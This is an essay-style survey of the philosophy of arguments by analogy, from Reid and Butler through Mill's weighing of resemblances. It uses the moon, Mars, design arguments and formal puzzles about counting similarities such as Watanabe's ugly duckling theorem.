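The names then encourage theories about the mind. Bodies affect one another by contact and pressure, so people suppose that whatever they are thinking about must touch the mind and leave an impression on it. The word "imagine" suggests there must be an image in the mind. In *Judgment*, the sixth of the *Essays*, Reid traces the prevailing theories of ideas and impressions to this comparison of mind to matter.

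Hume's account of belief uses both words. But he explains in a note to the *Treatise* that by "impression" he means the perception itself, not how it is produced. So he does not rely on the picture of an object pressing on the mind. He may still rely on another picture when he calls ideas fainter copies of impressions, since remembering a pain need not be like having a slight pain.

### Motives as weights

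Reid's main example is the comparison of a person choosing between two actions with a balance. The motives for each action are like the weights in the two pans. Some philosophers, he says, drew two conclusions from this:

1. A balance with equal weights cannot tip either way, so a person with equal motives cannot choose.
2. A balance must tip towards the heavier weight, so a person must act on the stronger motive.

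On this basis, some medieval philosophers held that a hungry ass between two equally inviting bundles of hay would starve. The story is usually named after Jean Buridan, though William Hamilton, who edited Reid's works, could not find it in Buridan's writings.

Reid calls the comparison of a person to a balance one of the strongest analogies between matter and mind, but says it is "too weak to support any argument", because a balance is dead matter and a person is active and intelligent. He parodies the argument with a dead animal, which moves only when something pushes it and stays where it is when pushed equally from opposite sides. Nobody would conclude that a living animal behaves the same way, yet a dead animal is at least as much like a living one as a balance is like a person.

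The parody is a good reply to anyone who relies on the balance alone, but it does not show that people can act against their strongest motive. Hume, for one, did not need the balance to conclude that motives determine actions, because he thought that people act as regularly as other things in nature. Reid made a better objection in his later *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), where he asks how anyone measures the strength of a motive. A shopkeeper can check each weight separately before putting it in the pan, but if the only sign that a motive is the strongest is that the person acts on it, then the second conclusion, that people must act on their strongest motive, is true but uninformative.

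Reid also has to show that the mind is active. In *Preliminary*, the essay that contains the chapter on analogy, he points out that all languages describe mental operations with active verbs, such as "seeing" and "reasoning", and says we should follow common usage until somebody proves it wrong. But he also says that all languages have phrases for weighing motives, and he warns readers not to be misled by them. So we cannot decide which phrases to trust just by checking whether all languages have them.

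### Looking at one's own mind

Reid would settle questions about the mind by observing it directly, through careful reflection. He distinguishes reflecting on the mind's operations from merely being conscious of them. An angry man is conscious of his anger, but he attends to the person who offended him. To reflect, he would have to turn his attention to the anger itself. Reid also accepts the structure of language and the way people act and think as lesser sources of evidence.

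This is supposed to do for the philosopher what dissection did for the anatomist, but Reid admits that it is difficult. Thoughts follow one another too fast to examine. People have spent their lives attending to external objects, and each mental operation draws attention to its object rather than to itself. Reid also accepts Hume's observation that an emotion starts to fade as soon as we attend to it. A body on a table, by contrast, does not change when someone looks at it, and a second anatomist can check what the first one found.

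Reflection is therefore more direct than analogy but not always more reliable. Reid's rule is most convincing on simple questions, such as whether people can choose between two actions when they have equally good reasons for each. Anyone who has taken one of two identical coins from a dish has some evidence that they can. Someone who compares the mind to a balance can reply that a small motive decided the choice without the person noticing it, which reflection cannot easily rule out.

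Reid himself compares reflection to examining an object closely after seeing it out of the corner of one's eye while busy with something else. This doesn't break his rule, because he uses the comparison to explain a distinction, not to infer anything about the mind from how eyes work.

### Butler's use of analogy

Reid knew of no author who had used analogy better than Bishop Joseph Butler. Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736) addresses deists, who believed that God made the world but rejected the claims of Christian revelation. According to Reid, Butler uses analogy only to answer objections to religious doctrines, not to prove the doctrines. He answers the objections by showing that they would count equally against things we know to be true of nature.

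One objection was that a just God would not have given a revelation to some nations and withheld it from others. Butler replied that nature distributes health, talent and knowledge just as unequally. A deist believes God is responsible for nature, so he must accept that God sometimes distributes benefits unequally.

An analogy needs much less resemblance to answer an objection than to support a conclusion. For Reid's argument about life on other planets, the planets must be like the earth in whatever makes life possible. To answer the deist, Butler needs nature and revelation to share only the feature the deist objects to. His reply works like the single contrary case that, in Aristotle, refutes a general statement.

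It also achieves less. Suppose a deist gives some doctrine a 30% chance of being true, then lowers this to 5% because of the objection. If Butler's reply succeeds completely, the figure returns to 30%. Raising it further would take evidence for the doctrine itself, which is why Reid recommends this use of analogy for truths "which have other evidence".

The deist can still look for a relevant difference. He might say that a message ought to reach everyone if everyone's salvation depends on it, whereas nobody's salvation depends on good health. Butler would then need another parallel.

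The reply also depends on what the objector already believes. An atheist can agree that nature and revelation are equally unjust, and conclude that a just God is responsible for neither. John Stuart Mill recalled in his *Autobiography* that his father, James, reasoned in roughly this way. Butler's book kept James Mill a Christian for some time by persuading him that it was at least as hard to believe that a good God had made the world as to believe that he was the source of Christian revelation. He later gave up both beliefs, though he still thought that Butler had refuted the deists.

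Reid's description does not fit the whole book. In the first chapter, Butler also uses analogy to support a conclusion about what happens to minds. He argues that we will probably survive death, partly on the grounds that birds and insects pass through great changes and go on living.

### Marks of design

Reid believed that the world has an intelligent maker, but he did not rest this on the world's resemblance to a machine. In *Judgment* he puts the argument as a deduction:

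1. If an effect shows marks of design, we can infer with certainty that its cause was intelligent.
2. The works of nature show the clearest marks of design.
3. So the works of nature have an intelligent cause.

Reid calls line 1 a first principle, meaning a truth that people rightly accept without proof. He thinks it cannot come from reasoning, because everyone believes it and even skilled philosophers defend it only by appealing to common sense. Archbishop Tillotson, for example, asked how long 20,000 blind men from remote parts of England would have to wander before they all met on Salisbury Plain and formed up as an army.

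Reid also argues that people cannot have learned line 1 from experience. He considers it a necessary truth, and experience shows only what has happened, not what must happen. He adds that we can learn from experience that one thing is a sign of another only by perceiving both together, and nobody perceives the design in another person's mind.

This gives Reid an answer to the objection that we have never seen a world being made, which he found in Hume's *Enquiry*, in a speech Hume gives to a follower of Epicurus. Reid says that if we could infer design only after observing designers and their works together, we would have no evidence that our own friends can think, because we see what they do and hear what they say but never see their understanding.

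Line 1 mentions only intelligence, so Reid, unlike Cleanthes, does not have to explain why the world's maker would not have a body too. He can even criticise the ancient philosophers for thinking that God must have worked from existing materials because human craftsmen do.

Kroeker (2024) argues that Reid thinks belief in a designer is instinctive but may also be rational, and explains this using Reid's account of how we perceive other people's inner states through natural signs. In *Hume, Reid, and signs of intelligence*, William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, considers Reid's response to Hume decisive, though defenders of Hume can reply in several ways.

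The first reply is that each of us observes design and its effects together in one case, our own. A woman who plans a shelf and then builds it is aware of her plan and sees the shelf. Other people have bodies like hers, speak as she does and build similar shelves, so inferring that they have minds is an analogy between very similar things. Reid could object that a single case hardly justifies our certainty about other people's minds. Hume could reply that habit explains the certainty, whether or not anything justifies it. Neither reply extends to the maker of a world, who need not resemble us in any of these ways.

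A defender of Hume can also accept line 1 and question line 2. If a "mark of design" is something that only an intelligent cause can produce, line 1 is true by definition, but we need a way to tell whether an eye has such a mark. If it is just a good fit between parts and a purpose, eyes certainly have such marks, but Philo's examples of plants and animals, and later Darwin's theory, count against line 1. A defender of Reid might try to separate real marks from apparent ones by comparing eyes with things we know people designed, but that would rely on the analogy again.

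Reid's own list of common errors includes the natural tendency to judge unfamiliar things by familiar ones, which has led people in every age to imagine God with a human shape and human passions. A follower of Hume can ask why seeing intelligence behind nature is not another case of this. Part of Reid's answer is that we could not live without inferring intelligence from what people do. That is a good reason to trust the inference about other people, but we could manage daily life without applying it to the origin of the world.

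## Mill's rule: resemblances against differences and unknown properties

Reid thought that the planets' likeness to the earth made life there somewhat probable, but he did not say how much each likeness should count. Mill gives a general rule in the chapter "Of Analogy" in *A System of Logic*. He weighs the known resemblances between source and target against their known differences, and compares both with what is still unknown about the target. His main examples are the moon and the planets, so we can check his judgement against later astronomy.

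### Likeness of relations and likeness of any kind

Mill complains that people use "analogy" more loosely than any other word, and he separates two senses. The older sense, which comes from mathematics and which Archbishop Whately still used, is a resemblance of relations. People call a country the "mother country" of its colonies because it has the same relation to them as a parent has to children, and someone might infer that the colonies owe it obedience. Someone might also argue that an elected assembly governs a nation best because a board chosen by the shareholders manages a company best. This argument requires only that Parliament have the same relation to the nation as the board has to the company, even if Parliament and the board are otherwise unlike.

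Mill sees nothing inherently weak in such arguments. In both a nation and a company, a few people manage affairs in which many have an interest. If someone could show that good or bad management depends mainly on this circumstance, the conclusion about Parliament would be as well founded as any induction. Otherwise, the argument may be worth nothing.

More often, Mill says, people call an argument analogical when it rests on any sort of resemblance but falls short of a complete induction. The rest of his chapter is about such arguments.

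### What a complete induction adds

Mill reduces arguments by analogy to a formula much like Bartha's three-line pattern, and points out that his formula fits all reasoning from experience, including the strictest induction.

Mill cannot separate analogy from induction by saying that analogy lacks a general premise, because he thinks no inference really rests on one. McRae (1974), in *Mill's System of Logic*, calls this the most important thesis in the book. When Mill was writing, the Duke of Wellington was still alive, and people were sure he would die. Their evidence was that John, Thomas and many others had died. "All men are mortal" already covers the Duke, so it cannot be separate evidence about him.

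A complete induction differs from an analogy because people have already compared instances and found that the inferred property always accompanies the shared ones. They may have used Mill's Method of Agreement, which looks for the one circumstance that all cases of an effect have in common, or his Method of Difference, which compares a case where the effect occurs with a case where it does not, when the two differ in only one circumstance. In an analogy, nobody has established this connection. Schaumann had not shown that drugs which bend a mouse's tail always relieve pain, and later experiments with small doses of meperidine found that they don't always do so.

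Mill also requires that the argument not rest only on shared properties that we know to be unconnected with the inferred property, although we need not know whether the others are connected with it. The inferred property must depend on something about the source, though we cannot tell what. We therefore exclude every property that we know to be irrelevant, and the target must share at least one of the rest. For example, a pharmacist who noticed that morphine and meperidine both came in brown bottles would exclude that property at once. If the two drugs shared no other property that might be relevant, the argument would be, in Mill's phrase, "put out of court".

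Later in the book, Mill also restricts analogy in the strict sense to arguments where we don't have even the slightest reason to suppose a real connection between the shared property and the inferred one. He admits that people also use the name for arguments with partial evidence of a connection. Schaumann's argument is probably one of these, since Straub had reported that other alkaloids do not bend the tail.

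### Why each resemblance counts

According to Mill, there can be "no doubt" that every resemblance that meets his condition makes the conclusion somewhat more probable. His reason depends on the distinction between *derivative* properties of a thing, which result from something else about it, and *ultimate* properties, which do not. Being a gas, for example, is a derivative property of air, because air is a gas only because it contains enough heat. Faraday had turned many other gases into liquids by removing heat.

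The argument runs as follows:

1. The inferred property is derivative, so it results from some of the source's ultimate properties.
2. If the target shared all of the source's ultimate properties, it would certainly have the inferred property.
3. If the target shares one ultimate property, it will also share whatever results from that, and the inferred property may be included.
4. If the target shares a derivative property, it probably also shares the ultimate property behind it, along with the other results of that ultimate property.
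5. So every resemblance is a reason to expect more resemblances, and the inferred property may be one of them.

In practice almost everything depends on line 4. Mill thinks that we can be certain of finding ultimate properties only in the chemical elements, and that living things probably have none, so what people observe about a planet, an animal or a drug is nearly always derivative. Meperidine illustrates how line 4 is supposed to work, because the drug's action on opioid receptors caused both the bent tail and the pain relief.

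The weakness of line 4 is that different causes can have the same effect, which Mill concedes is not unusual. He says that heat and hardness mostly depend on outside circumstances, which could act on any object. A stone in the sun may be as warm as a mouse, but its warmth is not evidence that it has blood. Mill can dismiss warmth as irrelevant here because we know how stones and mice get warm. When we don't know how a shared property arises, it may be just as irrelevant and add almost nothing to the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some present-day theories keep only a restricted version of Mill's claim, in which similarities of structure add strength and other similarities do not.

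A correct prediction does not prove that a resemblance was relevant. Isaac Newton noticed that combustible substances bend light strongly for their density. Diamond does too, so he guessed that it would burn. On similar grounds, he guessed that water contains something combustible. He was right both times, since diamond is carbon and water contains hydrogen. Mill points out in a note that scientists had still found no real connection between bending light and burning, so nobody could tell whether Newton had shown insight or just been lucky.

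### Nine properties out of ten

Differences count against the conclusion for the same reason that resemblances count for it. Things with different ultimate properties will generally have different derivative properties, so a known difference is a reason to expect unknown ones. Mill says it is certain that this holds on the whole. He is less confident two chapters later, where he says that among chemical elements and other natural kinds, unlikeness in one respect often goes with unlikeness in others, but that there are "innumerable anomalies and exceptions".

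The value of an analogy, on this account, depends on three quantities:

- how far the source and target are known to be alike;
- how far they are known to differ;
- how many of the target's properties remain unexplored.

In Mill's one numerical example, we observe the target at length and find that it agrees with the source in nine out of ten of its known properties. We may then conclude, "with a probability of nine to one" (90%), that it has any given derivative property of the source. This assumes that the properties we have examined are a fair sample of those we have not, so we expect nine tenths of the unexamined properties to agree as well.

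That calculation uses only two of the three quantities, the nine agreements and the one difference. To see what happens to the third, keep those fixed and suppose that the target has 12, 100 or 1,000 properties to compare with the source:

| Properties in all | Examined | Agreements found | Unexamined | Possible share of agreement overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 75% to 92% |
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 90 | 9% to 99% |
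| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 990 | 0.9% to 99.9% |

The lower figure in each range applies if none of the unexamined properties agree, and the higher figure applies if they all do. Mill's ratio is nine to one in every row, but in the first row the two things must be very much alike, while in the last they could be alike in almost nothing except the nine properties already found to agree. Mill knows this and requires "much observation" and a "tolerably extensive" knowledge of the subject, but he has no way of putting either requirement into the figure.

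A large number of unknown properties does not in itself defeat an analogy. A pollster can learn a good deal about millions of voters by questioning a thousand, if she picks them at random. But the properties we know are not a random sample. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew what a telescope reveals about a planet, such as its size, orbit and surface markings, but much less about its chemistry or air pressure. Nine resemblances in visible properties would be poor evidence about a property that depended on chemistry or air pressure.

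The ratio also takes no account of which property differs. If a body were like the earth in nine respects and differed only in having no water, the rule would give it a 90% chance of having inhabitants. It would give the same 90% whether the inferred property was very rare or found in nearly every body. The rule also requires that properties can be counted, which later critics have disputed.

The figure of nine to one is hard to reconcile with Book V of the *Logic*, where Mill describes the increase in probability that an analogy provides as "non-assignable and generally small". The two passages fit together best if the figure applies only to very close and thorough comparisons. His example of such a comparison is a newly discovered plant or animal that closely resembles a known one, but he gives no number for it and says only that we may expect general agreement, with some differences.

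### No inhabitants on the moon

Mill's longer example begins with the inference that the moon probably has inhabitants because the earth has them. He assumes that having inhabitants is a derivative property, which results from other facts about the earth, though we do not know which. Like the earth, the moon is solid, opaque and nearly spherical, turns on its axis, is made of materials that gravitate, and gets about as much heat and light from the sun. It also seemed to have, or to have had, active volcanoes. If we knew nothing else about the moon, Mill says, these resemblances would make inhabitants more probable, but it would be useless to try to estimate by how much.

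Mill then lists the differences. The moon is smaller than the earth, and its surface is more uneven and apparently volcanic all over. At least on the side facing the earth, it has no clouds and too little air to bend light, from which astronomers concluded that it has no water. Mill thinks these differences, counted simply as differences, might balance the resemblances, in which case the analogy would support neither conclusion.

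But animals on earth need air and water to live. If the moon has inhabitants, they must live in some completely different way, which depends on how the moon differs from the earth. Mill concludes that all the resemblances now count *against* the moon being inhabited.

This reversal is justified, though it looks paradoxical. Suppose an astronomer gives the moon a 20% chance of life that needs water and a 2% chance of life that doesn't. Learning that the moon is dry removes the 20% and leaves roughly the 2%. No known life on earth can do without water, so the earth's properties are evidently not enough to produce life that can. If the moon has life that doesn't need water, something the earth lacks must be responsible. Each further resemblance between the two bodies eliminates one thing that might have been responsible, and so lowers the 2%.

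Mill goes too far in applying this to all the resemblances. Any living thing needs a source of energy, and sunlight could supply it to creatures that need no water. Sunlight on the moon would therefore still count slightly in favour of life, even though the earth has it too.

By this point Mill has also stopped counting resemblances and differences. The moon's lack of water outweighs everything else because people know something about what animals need to live. That is knowledge of a connection, so the strongest part of the argument about the moon is not an analogy on the strict definition in Book V.

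Some items on Mill's list need revising. Lava once flowed on the moon, but most of its craters come from impacts, so its surface is not volcanic throughout. The moon is not completely dry either. *月球“寻水记”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Qianlong, reports that researchers found a mineral containing water molecules in soil that the Chang'e-5 probe brought back in 2020. There may also be ice. CNA's *China hunts for lunar ice in one of solar system's coldest places* (2026) describes plans for another Chinese probe, Chang'e-7, to look for it in craters near the south pole that never get sunlight. The launch was due in the second half of 2026, but RexMolón's *China aplaza la misión lunar Chang'e-7 y la búsqueda de agua* reports that a storm led China to postpone it until 2027.

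Astronomers had inferred that the moon had no water partly from its lack of clouds, but ice at the bottom of a dark crater forms no clouds. Their conclusion was too broad, but this hardly helps the case for inhabitants, because animals on earth need liquid water, not water locked in a crystal or frozen in permanent darkness.

### Snow on the planets

Mill thinks some planets resemble the earth much more closely than the moon does. They have an atmosphere and clouds, and therefore water or some similar fluid, and they show strong signs of snow near their poles. Parts of them may be no hotter or colder than some places where people live. The known differences are in average heat and light, speed of rotation, density, gravity and other things he considers secondary.

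For these planets the resemblances clearly outweigh the differences, so Mill says that the analogy favours inhabitants. But he gives the conclusion only "trifling weight", because people knew so few of the planets' properties compared with those they did not know. He accepts that an argument like Reid's points towards life, but thinks it too weak to support a belief.

He does not name the planets, but the polar snow fits Mars best. NASA gives the temperatures on Mars, EBSCO's *Mars's atmosphere* describes the clouds and polar caps, and Space.com's *Mars' atmosphere* gives the air pressure.

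| Mill on the planets | Mars as now known |
|---|---|
| An atmosphere | Yes, but with less than a hundredth of the earth's surface pressure |
| Clouds, and so water or a similar fluid | Clouds of water ice and of frozen carbon dioxide |
| Strong signs of snow near the poles | Polar caps of water ice and frozen carbon dioxide |
| Some places no more extreme than habitable parts of the earth | As warm as about 20°C, but as cold as about −140°C |

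Mill's list of resemblances is accurate but omits air pressure. NASA explains that the air on Mars is too thin for liquid water to last long on the surface. By Mill's reasoning about the moon, this fact counts against life on the surface today more heavily than all the resemblances count for it. It was among the planet's unknown properties when Mill wrote, so he was right to give the analogy so little weight.

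Some of the properties of Mars that were unknown in Mill's time also favoured the analogy with the earth. According to Geo News' *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars* (2026), the planet had thicker air, a warmer climate and liquid water on its surface for perhaps the first third of its history. Scientists now mostly ask whether microbes lived there billions of years ago. The early Mars they have in mind is much more like the earth than the planet Mill's contemporaries saw through their telescopes.

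### When analogies conflict

A target may also resemble two sources that point to opposite conclusions. Mill gives the examples of amber, which is like vegetable products in some ways and like minerals in others, and a painting that has some features of one master's work and some of another's. He assumes that nobody has found a mark that settles the question, such as a quality that appears only in one of the two painters' work.

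The search for past life on Mars has produced a conflict of this kind. In 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover took a sample called "Sapphire Canyon" from a rock in Jezero Crater. NASA JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) describes it as the mission's best candidate for containing signs of ancient microbial life. The rock has ring-shaped marks like a leopard's spots, which on Earth can be a sign of microbes, and it contains organic carbon. In July 2026 Geo News reported a closer study of this carbon and of carbon from a second rock about 100 metres away. The carbon resembles material that living things produce on Earth, but it also resembles material that forms on Earth without life, and carbon in meteorites. Corpolongo (2026), in *Are Martian organics remnants of ancient life?*, describes the same resemblances.

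If living and non-living processes were equally likely to leave carbon of this sort, finding it would not change the probability of either. Kyle Uckert, one of the study's leaders, told reporters that the result does not favour either origin, although it strengthens the evidence that Mars once had the ingredients and conditions for life. More resemblances of the same kind would not help researchers decide between the two origins. They need a feature that only one of the processes produces, and the rover's instruments cannot find one, so Uckert wants the samples brought to laboratories on Earth. *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism* likewise argues that scientists must examine explanations of the Jezero rocks that don't involve life before they infer anything about biology.

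### Adjacent cases

Mill concludes that an analogy has considerable value only when the target is an *adjacent case*. In the previous chapter he uses the phrase for cases close in time or place to those people have observed. Because the sun has risen every day for some five thousand years, we can be practically certain that it will rise tomorrow. We cannot be nearly as sure about a day twenty thousand years from now, since a cause too slow to notice in five thousand years might have a large effect by then. Knowing the causes helps, since someone who had only heard Niagara Falls might expect the sound to last forever, but someone who knew that the water was wearing away the rock would not.

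Closeness in place needs a further justification, because a cause that exists here may not exist somewhere else. Mill would expect a newly discovered planet of the sun to turn on its axis, because all the known planets do and the same individual cause probably set them all spinning. This reason would not apply to a planet of another star.

In his chapter on analogy, Mill calls a case adjacent if its circumstances are close to those of the known cases. Suppose a treatment has always worked for patients who were alike in ten ways, nobody knows which of the ten matter, and a new patient shares nine of them. Mill thinks we may have good reason to expect the treatment to work again, although this is only an analogy. But the missing circumstance must not be one we know the treatment requires. The moon has most of the earth's general features, but the few it lacks include air and water, so it is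 not an adjacent case for questions about animal life.

### Analogy as a guide-post

Mill says that no competent investigator will be content with an analogy, however probable it makes the conclusion, if a complete induction is possible. The investigator will use the analogy as "a mere guide-post" showing where to look more rigorously. In the example of the treatment, a doctor could find patients who differ from the earlier ones only in the tenth circumstance, and see whether they still recover.

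Mill thinks analogy is most valuable in science when it suggests which experiment to try. Even the faintest resemblance can do this, and the slight suspicion it raises may do a great deal of good. Like Nyrup, he thinks an analogy may be well worth following up even if it hardly makes its conclusion more probable.

Mill applies this to theories of light. He thinks nobody could test the wave theory by an actual induction, so he does not accept it as established, but he does not think scientists should ignore it. If the wave hypothesis explains known facts and correctly predicts new ones, light must at least behave very much like waves, and the likeness may well go further. The danger is that scientists will mistake the hypothesis for a proven truth, stop looking for other phenomena that light resembles, and miss the experiments those would have suggested.

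Mill thought speculation about the moon and planets was an exception. Nobody could experiment on them, so slight probabilities about their inhabitants were good only for "the pleasant exercise of imagination". Spacecraft can now investigate them. Life on earth needs water, and Perseverance is exploring Jezero Crater largely because it once held a lake. Other researchers study analogues on earth. *Multi-technique characterization of iron reduction by an Antarctic Shewanella* examines how an Antarctic bacterium alters iron minerals, to learn what traces similar microbes might have left on Mars. Some of these minerals can also form without life, so the researchers look for details of shape and composition that only the bacterium produces.

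### False analogies

In Book V, on fallacies, Mill describes two ways of misusing an analogy. The more common is to give too much weight to a resemblance that does provide some evidence. Mill blames this on too little imagination, though people sometimes blame it on too much. He reasons that someone who can think of only one comparison will overrate it because they don't see that other comparisons suggest different conclusions.

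Mill reserves the name "false analogy" for a worse mistake, relying on a shared property when the evidence suggests that it has no connection with the inferred one. His first example is an old defence of absolute monarchy: a father governs his family well without answering to his children, so a despot should govern well without answering to his subjects.

Mill is willing to suppose that fathers govern well, but he attributes this to their love for their children and their greater wisdom and experience. A despot is unlikely to love his subjects or to be wiser and more experienced than they are. The only thing fathers and despots share is that those they rule cannot hold them to account, and in families this unchecked power causes misery when the father lacks affection or good sense.

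This last observation makes the objection much stronger than pointing out a difference between families and states would. If a critic said only that a state is larger than a family, a defender of despotism could ask why size matters. Mill instead compares families with one another. Fathers are unaccountable in good and bad families alike, so unaccountable power cannot be what makes the good ones good. The defender could reply that some despots are wise and care about their people, but he would then be arguing from wisdom and affection, and would have to show that despots usually have them.

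Mill says that to establish an analogy between remote things, one has to show that the same law operates in both. A metaphor only asserts this, although a good one may suggest how to prove it. For example, people who favour education sometimes say that weeds spring up in uncultivated soil. Weeds do so because their seeds are everywhere and will grow almost anywhere, while useful plants need more care. Mill thinks the same is true of bad and good ideas. Studying weeds cannot show whether he is right, because that depends on how people acquire their ideas.

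## Whether resemblances can be counted

Mill's nine-to-one ratio is a precise version of advice still found in logic textbooks, that an argument by analogy is stronger the more ways source and target are alike and weaker the more ways they differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this advice into a rule in order to test it. If there is at least one resemblance and no reason to think otherwise, we may infer that the target has the further property, with some degree of support that rises with the number of resemblances and falls with the number of differences. We can apply this rule only if we can count the resemblances and differences.

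### One difference or three

It is unclear how to count the differences Mill lists between the earth and the moon. Astronomers inferred the moon's lack of water from its lack of clouds and air, so we could count these as three differences or as one. If two bodies agree in nine other respects, they agree in 90% of respects (nine of ten) when we count one difference, but only 75% (nine of twelve) when we count three. Agreements can be split just as easily. "Nearly spherical" could become "round when seen from above the pole" and "round when seen from above the equator", and we could keep adding viewpoints without limit.

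Counting only logically independent properties, meaning that none follows from the others, does not settle how many resemblances two things share, because we can choose independent properties in more than one way. Suppose we describe birds by whether they are white and whether they are large. We could instead describe them by whether they are white and whether they are "matched", where a matched bird is either both white and large or neither. Each pair of properties gives the same information, and within each pair neither property follows from the other. Yet a large white bird and a small dark one have no resemblance under the first description and one under the second, because both are matched.

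A zoologist would be right to reject "matched", but the objection can't be purely logical, because someone who grew up with the second vocabulary could define "large" just as artificially, as "both white and matched, or neither".

### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if we avoid choosing a vocabulary by counting every property that any vocabulary could express, all things are equally alike. He named the result after Hans Christian Andersen's "The Ugly Duckling" because, on this count, an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

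The two properties of birds are enough to show how the proof works. They give four kinds of bird:

1. white and large
2. white and small
3. dark and large
4. dark and small

A predicate, such as "is white" or "is dark or small", applies to some of these kinds and not to others. Predicates that apply to exactly the same kinds, such as "is white" and "is not dark", count as one because they express the same resemblance. Each predicate either applies or does not apply to each of the four kinds, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, including one that applies to every bird and one that applies to none.

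Now take two birds of different kinds. Any predicate true of both must include both their kinds. We can still include or leave out each of the other two kinds, so exactly 2 × 2 = 4 predicates are true of both birds. It makes no difference which two kinds we started with:

| Birds compared | Predicates true of both |
|---|---|
| Large white, small white | white; white or large; white or small; white or dark |
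| Large white, small dark | white and large, or dark and small; white or small; dark or large; white or dark |

The first pair looks more alike because both birds are white. But the second pair shares the predicate "matched" instead of "white", and simply counting shared predicates gives the two equal weight.

With *n* kinds there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two things of different kinds share 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that another 2ⁿ⁻² are true of only the first thing, and another 2ⁿ⁻² of only the second. So as long as the number of kinds is finite, the two things always share a third of the predicates true of either.

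The philosopher Nelson Goodman gives a quicker argument in "Seven Strictures on Similarity". He assumes that every class of things, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a property. If the universe contained only three things, any two would belong together in two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. In a universe of *n* things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. This is Watanabe's formula, except that *n* is now the number of individual things. Blumson thinks the assumption about classes needs its own defence, and so works with predicates instead.

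Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, groups the theorem with Goodman's best-known puzzle, about the invented colour "grue". An emerald is grue if it has been examined and is green, or if it has not been examined and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, yet nobody expects the next one to be blue. Watanabe treats the theorem and the puzzle as examples of how conclusions can depend on the choice of language and logic.

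Nobody who argues by analogy counts every predicate. Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity, and left out such predicates as "crooked or edible". He was right to leave them out, but he had to decide which predicates mattered before he could count them.

### Real properties and weights

Many philosophers reply that "white or small" is not a genuine property and does not belong on the list. Blumson answers that we cannot identify the bad predicates by looking for the word "or". "Red" is a single word, but it covers scarlet, crimson and other shades, so it is equivalent to a long string of alternatives. Nor can we keep only the most specific descriptions. In the bird example, these are the four kinds themselves, so two birds of different kinds would have nothing in common, and all such pairs would again be equally alike. Blumson finds a similar fault in David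 Armstrong's influential theory, though he does not claim to have refuted every theory of this sort.

His own solution is to keep all the properties but weight them by how natural or important they are. "Red or orange", for example, should count for more than "yellow or purple", because red things and orange things look alike. With suitable weights, two swans can again be more alike than a swan and a duckling.

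This may be the right account of resemblance, but someone arguing by analogy needs more than a fixed set of weights. Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, compare two 1982 Mustang hatchbacks of the same model. If one is worth about $3,500, the other probably is too, but we can't conclude that one is red because the other is. The cars resemble each other to the same degree in both arguments, so the degree of resemblance can't explain why only the first is good.

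Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, emphasises that this is true of any measure of similarity that ignores the conclusion, however well constructed it is. If two children look alike in many ways, that could be a reason to expect them to take the same size of shirt, but not to expect them to have the same first name. The weights given to resemblances therefore have to change with the property being inferred.

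### Swans and line segments

A defender of counting could make the weaker claim that every resemblance adds some support, even if the amount varies with the conclusion. For instance, if red were slightly more common among Mustangs than among cars in general, the make of the car would give a little support even to the conclusion about paint.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein's example of swans and line segments counts against even this claim. It matches the relation "has the same colour as", among swans, with the relation "is congruent with", which for line segments means having the same length. The two relations have the same logical form:

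- Every swan has the same colour as itself, and every segment is congruent with itself.
- If one swan has the same colour as another, the second has the same colour as the first, and likewise for congruent segments.
- If one swan has the same colour as a second, and the second as a third, then the first has the same colour as the third. This is also true of congruence.

Swans of the same colour are commonly found in groups. The counting rule implies that this gives some support to the idea that congruent line segments are found in groups too, which is absurd.

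The rule still fails if we take into account the countless ways in which swans and line segments differ. Those differences only reduce the support, when there should be none at all. Counting only structural resemblances, as some present-day theories do, doesn't help either, because these resemblances are all structural.

### A fair sample of properties

Counting resemblances is much easier to justify if the properties we know are a fair sample, as Mill's ratio assumes. In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod made this assumption explicit, supposing that the known properties of the source are a random sample of all its properties with respect to whether the target shares them. If the target shares most of the known properties, it probably shares most of the others too, since otherwise we would be unlikely to have found so many shared ones.

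A botanist compares a newly found plant with a familiar one, using a checklist of 200 characters such as leaf shape and number of petals. She draws ten characters by lot and finds that the plants agree in nine. If they agreed in only half of the 200, the chance of finding nine or more agreements in ten would be about 1%. If they agreed in 180, the chance would be about 74%. Nine agreements are therefore strong evidence that the plants agree in far more than half of the list. If she thought every proportion of agreement equally likely beforehand, she should give the next character she draws a 10 in 12 chance of agreeing, or 83%. This is a little below Mill's 90% because ten is a small sample.

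The botanist does not need to know how the characters are connected, but she has a checklist that settles what counts as one character, and she chose the ten by lot. People who argue by analogy usually have neither a checklist nor a random sample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the stock of properties that Harrod's sample is supposed to come from is poorly defined, so the proportion of agreements depends on how we divide up the properties. The sample is also biased, because an advocate of the analogy will pick out resemblances and a critic differences.

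The encyclopedia calls the presentation of an analogy "always partisan", which may be too strong, since people also use analogies when they have nobody to persuade, as Schaumann did alone with his mice. But bias can enter even then, because people often choose a source for its resemblance to the target. Suppose the botanist compares her plant with 100 others, each of which agrees with it in half of the 200 characters. If she checks ten random characters each time, she should expect about one of the 100 to agree in nine or more by luck. If she picks out that plant and forgets the rest, she will greatly overestimate how much the two have in common.

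Even a fair sample supports a conclusion only about a typical character from the list. If the botanist wants to know whether the new plant is poisonous, she has chosen that character because it interests her, not at random. Closely related plants might agree in most characters but often differ in this one, just as two cars of the same model often differ in color.

### Ignorance about what matters

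In *Quantitative Analysis of Analogy*, Stuart Russell (1986) defends counting resemblances without treating the known properties as a random sample. He assumes only that the descriptions of source and target include some features relevant to the conclusion, although we don't know which. From this he derives the probability that a source with a given degree of similarity will give the right answer.

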